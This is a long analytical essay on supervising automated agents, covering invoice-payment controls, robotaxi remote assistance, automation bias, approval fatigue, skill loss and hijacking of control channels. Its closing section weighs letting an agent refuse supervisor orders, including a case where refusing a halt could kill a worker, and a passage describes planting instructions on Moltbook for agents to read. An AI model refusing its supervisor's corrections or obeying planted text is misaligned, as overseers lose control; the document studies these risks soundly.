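Staged permissions reduce the amount at stake while the supervisor gathers evidence. The agent might move 10 accounts, then 100, then the rest, with a check after each batch. Small batches often miss rare faults, so a clean first batch mainly shows that the agent does not fail often. If one account in 200 fails, a batch of 10 will contain no failures about 95% of the time, and a batch of 100 about 61% of the time.

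A person shouldn't have to review every irreversible act. A car can't wait for permission to brake, so its developers have to check the braking software before the car goes on the road. Sending a routine email is irreversible too, but preventing the occasional bad one usually isn't worth the time a person would spend checking them all. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example when an insurance policy lapses because the bill is still awaiting approval.

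Fixed rules can do some of the checking. Gardhouse and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of its model Claude as the manager of an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes below cost. Results improved in Anthropic's offices with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO". The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A payment system that refused to release any item below cost without a person's approval would have prevented these losses on the cubes and the PlayStation, however persuasive the customer was. It would not have stopped the agent from ordering live fish, which would have required a limit on purchases.

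### An agent that pays invoices

The following design, in which all figures are invented, combines several of these powers. A company receives 400 invoices a day. Its agent compares each one with the order and the delivery record, then prepares the payment:

| Type of payment | Invoices a day | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000, known supplier, matching order and delivery | 340 | Nobody |
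| $1,000 to $20,000, or no matching order | 54 | A clerk |
| Over $20,000, or a new or changed bank account | 6 | A clerk and a manager, after a call to the supplier's known phone number |

If the clerk needs 3 minutes for an ordinary approval and 15 for a large one, she spends a little over four hours a day on approvals. Approving the small payments as well would take another 17 hours a day, which is more than two extra clerks could work.

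All payments then wait in a queue until 3 pm on the next working day, when the company sends them to its bank. During this undo period, anyone in the finance department can cancel a payment. Most suppliers allow 30 days, so a day's wait does no harm. An invoice marked urgent needs a person's approval to skip the queue, since fraudsters often create urgency.

The payment system also limits small, unapproved payments to a total of $100,000 a day, compared with a normal daily total of $85,000. The limit has to be in the payment system because a faulty agent might ignore a limit of its own. A pause button freezes the whole queue, but the manager can still release tax payments and wages by hand.

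Suppose a fault makes the agent prepare every small payment twice. If the payments are spread over an eight-hour day, they reach the $100,000 limit in less than five hours, and the system alerts the clerk. About $50,000 of the queue is duplicates, but none of it has left the company. She has until 3 pm the next day to pause the queue, cancel the duplicates and release the rest. If she shut the agent down without touching the queue, the duplicates would still go out.

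The design is weaker against a dishonest employee. Suppose an employee submits ten false $900 invoices a day for goods that she has recorded as delivered. The records match, the amounts are small, and the total of $94,000 stays below the limit. If the clerk checks 20 of the day's 350 small payments at random, the clerk has about a 45% chance of drawing at least one false invoice. Even if the clerk recognises it immediately, an average of about $11,000 will have gone out on earlier days. A longer undo period would save some of that money, but more random checks would expose the fraud sooner.

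### Direct control or advice only?

Companies disagree about whether a distant supervisor should drive a stuck vehicle. Tesla allows it as a last resort, while Aurora lets supervisors advise its trucks but not steer them remotely. The better choice depends on what has failed. If the vehicle works but its software cannot interpret traffic cones, advice is enough. If the driving software has failed, nothing on board can follow advice, but a remote driver could still move the vehicle as long as its cameras, brakes and connection to the supervisor work. If the connection has failed too, the vehicle depends on its own fallback system or on somebody getting in.

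If Zhu's account of Wuhan is right, remote drivers would have been as helpless as remote advisers. If the driving software was at fault instead, remote drivers might have cleared the roads, though slowly. Ten drivers who needed five minutes per car would have taken 50 minutes to move 100 cars.

The reason to limit supervisors to giving advice is that letting them drive is risky. Remote drivers have to steer using a delayed picture, and Tesla has reported three crashes that happened while remote drivers were in control. A channel that carries driving commands is also more useful to an intruder, as "Who else could take control?" explains. But if a company allows only advice, some of its cars will stand in traffic until a person arrives, as Luka's did for more than an hour.

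Limiting remote driving to low speeds makes the choice less stark, because even at 2 mph a remote driver can move a car out of an expressway lane once traffic behind has stopped or slowed. This ability is useful for robotaxis on fast roads, where a stationary car is in danger within minutes. A delivery robot on a pavement needs it less, because it can usually wait for someone to collect it.

Robotaxis should also let a person at the scene take the wheel. This is how Luka's car left the expressway in Wuhan and how a police officer moved the Waymo car that had blocked an ambulance in Austin. Manual driving works without a network and gives remote attackers no new way in. It requires a steering wheel, which is detachable in some newer robotaxis, such as Baidu's RT6. A company that removes the wheel needs to give rescuers another way to move the car.

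Direct control is easier to provide for software, because the supervisor can usually log in to the same systems as the agent. She doesn't need all of the agent's powers to be useful. In the invoice design, the company can give its finance staff a login that can freeze the queue and cancel payments but cannot create or approve them. If someone steals the login or uses it by mistake, the company pays its suppliers late and has to call them to explain.

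## Does human supervision make automated systems safer?

A supervisor makes an agent safer only if she prevents more harm than she causes. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that overseers can introduce errors. The supervisor's wrong answer at the school bus in Austin was such an error, because the car had already stopped correctly.

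A supervisor can add more errors than she prevents if the agent is rarely wrong. Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. Its supervisor reviews every decision, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides one correct decision in 500. Over 1,000 decisions, she prevents 0.8 errors and adds about 2. Suppose instead that she reviews only the cases the agent flags, and that it gets 10% of those wrong. Over 1,000 flagged cases, with the same catch and override rates, she prevents 80 errors and adds 1.8.

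More generally, let e be the error rate among the decisions she reviews, d the share of errors she catches, and f the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides. She reduces the number of errors if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

At the rates above, supervision helps only if the agent is wrong more than about once in 400 decisions. A useful supervisor can therefore become harmful as the agent improves, even if she gets no worse at her job.

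The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors are often much more harmful than others. If a missed error costs $10,000 and a wrong override costs $100, the supervisor in the first example prevents $8,000 of losses per 1,000 decisions and causes $200. Supervision can therefore be worthwhile for a very reliable agent that deletes databases, even if it would do more harm than good for an equally reliable agent that sorts email.

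Reviewing only the cases an agent refers also has a drawback, because it relies on the agent to identify its own difficult cases. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions and refers 500 cases to its supervisor, 50 of them errors. She corrects 40 and adds about one, leaving 61 errors. If she reviewed all 100,000 decisions, she would correct 80 errors but add 200, leaving 220. Referral leaves far fewer errors in this example, but nobody reviews the 50 errors the agent did not refer.

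It is unclear how well real agents choose what to refer to a human. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations even when other evidence shows they are wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a computer aid that was usually right did worse than those without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it.

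In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six small Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it contained an error that automatic checks caught; and in two, it contained an error that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

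Participants readily noticed the errors that caused a failed check, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors, which did not cause one. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the error, compared with 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. Some of the extra time went into making the repair, so the difference does not only reflect how carefully they checked the code.

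A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants fixed half of the silent errors that came directly after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results.

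In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and drew on earlier evidence of this kind to argue that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that a nominal human check can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift blame from the agency that chose it to the person who operates it. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Green was writing about tools such as risk scores, where an official sees one recommendation at a time, but his demand for evidence applies at least as well to agents, which give a supervisor much more to check.

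The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do better than either partner when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. They did worse in decision tasks and better in tasks that involved creating something.

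These averages fit the net-benefit formula, because a person who is weaker than the AI has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change. But they don't settle whether supervision is worthwhile, because most of the experiments measured average performance, while a supervisor may be there to stop one disaster in 10,000 decisions. Many of the experiments also had people take advice from a system, which is a different job from watching one act.

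Agents sometimes perform better when they work with a person. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), collaboration improved agents' performance with both real and simulated users. A person can supply information the agent has no way to get, such as which of two flights she would prefer. This is easier to do well than second-guessing a decision the agent already has the information to make.

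### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. When people get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day and nearly all are harmless, they stop reading them. This approval fatigue is understandable, but it means the rare dangerous request gets as little attention as the rest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. During each tester's coding session, a research firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a program that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

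The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the check alone. Testers could easily cancel out that gain by also refusing a few harmless commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The company did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked, so nobody can calculate its net benefit. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't work but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

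People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately, a second relied on automated review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

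The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points below the group that approved each action and 14.5 points below automated review. Rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133.

The gap between roughly 60% in Yan's experiment and 13.6% in Anthropic's may be partly due to how often problems occurred. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive, and participants had just practised on examples. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary requests, which is closer to real work. If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the net-benefit formula overstates how much supervisors of reliable agents help, because d falls along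 with e.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that reads a password or deletes a file may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests, but a survey can't show whether this explains the difference.

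Requests for approval are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

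Asking supervisors fewer and better questions should help. One way to ask fewer is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment where it can act without permission because its commands can't reach anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox protects users only if somebody has set its boundary correctly. Another way is to ask about whole plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Many of those rejected plans may be matters of taste, but the rejections show that people do object when a question is worth reading.

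### What experienced users do

Anthropic's usage study from February 2026 describes how people change their supervision of agents with practice. It covers millions of interactions, including those with Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

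Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

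The less favourable reading is that people tire of the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of permission requests, and it suspects that many click reflexively. The approval rate alone gives this reading only limited support, since most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. The planted commands are stronger evidence, because approving those was always wrong.

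The rise in interruptions is harder to explain by fatigue, but it does not show that people are catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. They may also give the agent longer turns. If their turns lasted nearly twice as long, the same number of interruptions per minute would raise the rate per turn from 5% to 9%.

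The same developer may click through requests without reading them and still watch the screen closely enough to notice when the agent opens the wrong folder. The usage data can't show how well she notices errors, because they record what users did and not which errors they missed. The data also come mostly from software work, where a person can run the result and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or different where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

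### Losing the skill to supervise

Human supervisors can lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system, and rebuilding those skills can take months. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice, but she needs more skill than someone who does the job every day because failures tend to happen in unusual conditions.

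Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of supervisors hides the problem, because they learned to do the work by hand before it was automated and rely on that knowledge for years. Their successors may never acquire it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

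Some evidence suggests that people supervise software agents better when they are skilled in the underlying work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, a company can't replace a programmer who knows the work with someone who only has long experience supervising agents.

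### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a plan and foreseeing side effects, all from more material than she can read. She takes shortcuts and gets less practice at the work, so she becomes worse at judging it.

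Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even less likely. This could happen even if no developer intends it. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and don't show one in operation.

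Little of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on lasting decline in skill concerns agents. They cite the colonoscopy study, an experiment on brain connectivity in people writing essays with ChatGPT, and a review of students who rely on AI dialogue systems. Their evidence on coding agents includes the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, a workshop paper, a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Interviewing people once can reveal that they take shortcuts, but can't show that they used to be more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment on boredom among people supervising several uncrewed vehicles, which is closer to supervising agents but concerns attention more than skill.

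The claim also treats two causes of decline as one. A developer who hands her coding to an agent and never checks it would lose practice too, probably faster than one who reads every line. The loss of skill therefore comes from no longer doing the work, and careful checking may slow it. Oversight itself better explains tiredness, and the evidence on agents is more direct there. Refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% over a session.

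Most of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose come from older research on automation and make sense under either explanation:

- The supervisor records her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- She reviews related actions together and approves only those that need human judgement.
- She regularly does the underlying task without AI.
- She takes enforced breaks and rotates between tasks.
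- The company separates her role from that of people who benefit when she approves, and drops targets that reward speed.
- The company plants known errors to find out whether she notices them.

Several of these remedies take time, which the company hoped to save by using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less, and that measuring a supervisor's attention is a form of workplace surveillance. The remedies should be tested with agents, because one that works for a pilot or a baggage screener may not work for someone reviewing code.

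They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The improvement between rounds in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment partly supports the objection, but it came after explicit feedback, which ordinary work seldom provides.

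Others argue that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that people rarely study explanations in detail and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Screen design also cannot make up for shifts that are too long.

The last objection is that better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what people want, will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on people's preferences depends on the judgement of the same people whose attention is failing. This answer is good for agents that can do serious damage, but weaker for routine decisions, where the net-benefit formula gives a reason to remove the supervisor once an agent is reliable enough. Anthropic's automatic check also challenges human approval, because it doesn't need perfect agents or attentive people.

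### Testing an arrangement

A company can find out whether its supervisors help by testing them together with the agent. Zhu and Cai would give an agent more scope only where there is evidence that people or software can detect its failures and recover from them safely. Such evidence requires at least four measures:

| Measure | How to get it | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Plant known faults and count how many she stops | She catches faults that raise an alarm and misses the silent ones |
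| Delay | Time each case from the fault to her action | The slowest cases outlast the period in which she can undo the damage |
| Wrong intervention | Ask a second expert to re-examine her overrides | She spoils more correct decisions than she saves |
| Recovery | Time a drill until the system is back in a correct state | The backup works, but nobody knows which work is missing |

Airport security tests baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they inspect. The company in the invoice design could run similar tests on the clerk who approves payments, about 1,200 of which need a person's approval each month. Suppose it adds 40 faulty payments to a month's total, which the system cancels automatically if she approves them. If she stops 30 of these and also 24 correct payments, she detects 75% of the planted faults and wrongly stops about 2% of correct payments.

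If six real faults occur in a normal month, the supervisor can expect to stop four or five of them and delay 24 correct payments. Although she delays more correct payments than she stops false ones, she still saves money overall if a false payment loses $5,000 and a delay costs $50. She then prevents about $22,500 in losses a month, and her delays cost $1,200, not counting her wages.

With only 40 planted faults, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. The test also gives her almost eight times as many faults as usual, which may keep her unusually alert. Spreading the planted faults over a year would be more realistic but slower. Measuring how often she intervenes wrongly takes even more data if she rarely does so. If she wrongly overrides one correct decision in 500, a test with 500 correct decisions has a 37% chance of recording no wrong overrides.

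The planted faults should include silent ones, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had little trouble with faults that made a check fail. Asking supervisors how confident they feel is a poor substitute for planting faults. Heart rate and the amount of typing also didn't distinguish people who found the silent faults from those who missed them. Time spent on the task did, but a company that set a minimum review time might only teach people to wait before clicking. It is safer to respond to missed faults with a break or more training than with punishment, which would encourage supervisors to stop everything.

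The company should run the same cases through the agent alone and through an automatic check, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. Without that comparison, a supervisor who catches 75% of faults looks valuable even if software already catches the same faults.

Drills can test things that planted faults can't, such as whether a stop command reaches every helper the agent has started. The company should hold some drills without warning or at night, when the person with the right login may be asleep. For the billing agent, it could halt a copy of the migration at account 6,201 and have the supervisor finish it without losing or duplicating an account.

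Skill loss takes longer to measure. The clerk could process 50 invoices a month without the agent, and a colleague could check her work against known answers. If her accuracy on equally difficult invoices fell over a year, the company would have evidence of the decline Bainbridge predicted. It could then give her more unaided work before an emergency required it.

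## Who else could take control?

An intruder could use any power that lets a distant supervisor correct an agent. With a supervisor's access, the intruder could approve a fraudulent payment or advise a stopped self-driving car to drive on. The intruder could also lock out the rightful supervisor by narrowing permissions. Even the power to undo changes is dangerous, because restoring a month-old copy of a database erases a month of work.

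A car dealership in Austin, Texas, fitted the cars it sold with devices that could keep them from starting and sound their horns, which helped it repossess cars when buyers fell behind on payments. In 2010, someone used the system on more than 100 customers, as Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*. Some were stranded, missed work and had to call tow trucks. The dealership first suspected mechanical faults. Police later arrested a 20-year-old man the dealership had dismissed, and accused him of using a former colleague's password. The trouble ended when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

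### One channel for a whole fleet

The dealership had closed the man's own account, but he used a colleague's login to get a list of all 1,100 cars that carried the device, according to a report Schneier quotes in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*. If each car had needed its own password, he would have had to start again for every customer.

Central control can still be safer on average. As an invented example, suppose a company has 3,000 robots with separate passwords, and thieves have a 1% chance of hijacking each robot in a given year. The company should expect to lose control of about 30 robots a year. If it moves them all to one well-guarded system with a 0.1% yearly chance of a breach, the average falls to three. But the company would then lose no robots in most years and all 3,000 at once in a rare year. For robotaxis, this is worse than 3,000 separate thefts, because the stopped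 cars block each other and ambulances. A whole fleet is also a more valuable target, so attackers will work harder to take it, and the chance of a breach may rise above 0.1%.

An attack on Stryker, a US medical technology firm, shows how many devices one command can affect. In March 2026, attackers remotely wiped tens of thousands of its employees' devices without using malware (Paganini, 2026). An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service that IT departments use to manage company computers and phones. Companies normally use its wipe command to protect data, for example when somebody loses a laptop. Stryker said its medical devices were unaffected, but its electronic ordering systems were still down almost a week later.

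### Ways in

Stealing a supervisor's login is a common way to take control. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security firm Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks reported credential theft. Thales sells protection against such theft, but the Texas case fits the pattern. If each login opens the whole fleet, every extra one adds risk. With 70 supervisors and a 0.5% yearly chance of losing each login, a thief has about a 30% chance of getting at least one in a year.

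A supplier can put the same weakness into many products. In July 2015, security experts publicly showed that they could control a Jeep's systems remotely. The weakness was in radios made by Harman, which Fiat Chrysler had fitted to models ranging from family cars to Ram pickups. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). An intruder could have altered and controlled some of these vehicles' systems even though they had human drivers.

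Fiat Chrysler did not accept that the weakness was a defect in the legal sense. It wrote that exploiting it took extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time writing code. This is less reassuring for a fleet than for a single car, because an attacker may be able to do the slow work once, on their own car. Still, nobody seems to have been harmed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), which opened the agency's inquiry, recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries. The company said there had been no unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

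The mobile network provider closed the long-range route within days. Repairing the cars' own software took far longer, because owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. About 80% of the vehicles had been repaired after a year and 98.6% after two, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

A company's servers can also give the wrong person access to a whole fleet. In early 2026, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and look at maps of their owners' homes. He reported the flaw through a news site instead of exploiting it.

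DJI sent out two automatic updates, on February 8 and 10, which required no action from owners. The channel that had exposed the robots also let the company repair them much faster than Fiat Chrysler could repair its cars. But DroneXL (2026) reported that at least one vulnerability was still open on February 17. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January and has since fixed it fully. It reports finding no evidence that anyone misused customers' data, and attributes the activity it saw "primarily" to researchers' testing, which leaves open what the rest was.

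Forged instructions are especially dangerous for software agents because many of them read their supervisor's orders as ordinary text, alongside emails and web pages that anyone could have written. On January 31, 2026, the security firm Wiz told Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes exposed access tokens for 1.5 million agents' accounts, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. A stranger could have used the tokens to forge posts from any of these agents.

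Wiz also found that it could edit existing posts, so an intruder could have planted instructions where thousands of agents would read them. Whether an agent then did anything harmful would have depended on its design and on what its owner let it do elsewhere. Moltbook closed the last of the holes a little over three hours after Wiz made contact. Wiz does not say whether anyone had misused them, but another researcher found the underlying problem independently, so others could have found it too. Some private messages contained keys to other services, and securing Moltbook's database would not have cancelled any keys that had already been copied.

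An authorised insider could misdirect a vehicle without breaking into the system. Suppose a remote assistant deliberately gives a robotaxi one false answer in every 500. Each would look like an honest mistake, such as the one at the school bus in Austin. A manager who re-examines a random 1% of the assistant's answers would come across about one false answer for every 50,000 the assistant gives. Waymo checks its assistants' criminal records and driving histories, which may exclude some risky applicants but can't predict who will later accept a bribe or give in to a threat.

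### Overseas robotaxi staff

Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines worried politicians in both US parties. Senator Markey, a Democrat, warned in his February 2026 letter that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as MLex reported. Carter (2026), a House Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based assistants.

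Waymo replied that its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that the car can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States can use the tool that nudges a stopped car out of its lane. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that nobody can hack into a car "and drive it remotely". SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that his assurance does not address how well Waymo protects the advice its assistants send.

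If Waymo describes its system correctly, Markey's phrase overstates what an attacker could do from a captured centre. The attacker could give false answers to cars that asked for help, one at a time, and some of those answers would work. That is serious, but it would not let the attacker steer thousands of cars. Waymo would presumably cut the centre off once it noticed the attack. Since half of its assistants work overseas, it could then lose much of its capacity to answer requests, and stopped cars might wait in traffic as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

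The location of staff is a poor guide to how much an intruder could do because, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla lets its staff drive cars remotely but only Waymo uses assistants abroad. The office argues more persuasively that overseas centres may be subject to foreign laws instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection, which could make an insider in Manila harder to investigate than one in Michigan. Waymo's assurances about its assistants also barely cover software updates. Anyone who could send the fleet a false update might change how every car drives without going through the assistants.

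### Defences and what they cost

Authentication establishes who is sending a command. A strong form requires a physical key as well as a password, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. The drawback is that an engineer on duty at 3 am who has left her key at home can't stop a faulty agent. Authentication is also of little use unless the system then checks what the person may do. DJI's servers accepted Azdoufal as a genuine customer but wrongly let him reach other people's robots.

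Under least privilege, each account has only the powers its job requires. After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) advised companies to limit which actions an administrator can take and on which devices. Waymo's arrangement follows this principle if only its US team can move a car. But the person who sees a problem may not be allowed to fix it. An assistant in the Philippines who finds a car stuck in a fast lane has to hand the case to someone else, which takes time.

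A limit on reach restricts how many agents one account can command in a given period. If the Texas system had let each account disable only five cars a day, the intruder would have needed 20 days to disable 100. But a company sometimes has good reason to command its whole fleet quickly. With a limit of 20 cars an hour for each account, ten people would need five hours to recall 1,000 robotaxis from a blackout.

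Two-person approval can loosen that limit by letting a second person authorise a larger command. CISA recommends it for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. Suppose a company has ten administrators and thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each one's login in a year. The chance that they steal at least one is about 10%, but the chance that they steal at least two is only 0.4%. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they are not if the same email deceives the whole department. An intruder who can create accounts could also use a new one to give the second approval, so CISA recommends requiring two-person approval for changes to administrators' roles too.

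Requiring a second person's approval causes delay, and that person may approve requests without reading them. If 200 faulty agents are each deleting one record a second, they will delete 120,000 records during a ten-minute search for a second approver. It makes sense to let one person pause a few agents alone and to require two for anything that changes what a fleet does.

A local stop is a button or switch on the agent itself that works regardless of what commands arrive over the network. It protects people near the machine even if an intruder controls every account. But a passer-by can press it as a joke, or a frightened passenger can press it on an expressway. A local stop also helps only if somebody notices that something is wrong. A Romo owner who saw the vacuum chasing the cat could have switched it off, but would have had no reason to do so if a stranger was secretly watching through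 its camera.

Tamper-evident logs help investigators establish who did what. In one common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later code. An intruder with full control could recalculate all the codes, so someone outside the company's systems needs to keep copies of the latest ones. Such logs do not prevent anything, and they keep more information about people for longer. They may also point to the wrong person. Aurora records every remote assistance session under the assistant's user ID, but in Texas such a log would have named the colleague whose password the intruder used. The police traced the commands to a computer instead.

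### Should an agent refuse a harmful command?

If these defences fail, the last protection is the agent's own refusal. Suppose an agent runs the robots in a warehouse and receives an order from the supervisor's account to drive them at full speed while workers are on the floor. An agent that refuses harmful orders will protect the workers, whoever sent the order.

Suppose the supervisor herself orders the robots to halt because she can see a worker whom a faulty sensor has missed. The agent detects nobody in the way and calculates that a sudden halt would tip over a loaded shelf, so it judges her order harmful and refuses. It is following the same rule as before, but this time its refusal may kill the worker.

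The agent has to judge a command with the same reasoning that the command may be meant to correct. A supervisor most needs obedience when her agent is wrong, but a mistaken agent has no reliable way to know that it is mistaken. If the agent instead obeys every order sent from her account, it will also obey a hijacker who is using that account.

If hijackings are rare, most of the commands an agent refuses will be rightful ones. Suppose one command in 10,000 comes from a hijacker, and the agent refuses 90% of hijackers' commands and one in 200 of the others. Over 10,000 commands it will refuse about 51, of which at most one comes from a hijacker. That may be acceptable if the supervisor can usually repeat her order with an explanation, but it is not if the 50 or so refusals of rightful commands are concentrated in the cases where the agent is faulty and she most needs it to change course.

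One compromise lets the agent refuse orders to act but never an order to stop:

| Design | The supervisor corrects a faulty agent | A hijacker orders something harmful | A hijacker orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every command | It complies | It does the harm | It stops |
| May refuse any command | It may refuse even to stop | It refuses if it recognises the harm | It may continue |
| May refuse anything except a stop | She can stop it but may not be able to redirect it | It refuses if it recognises the harm | It stops |

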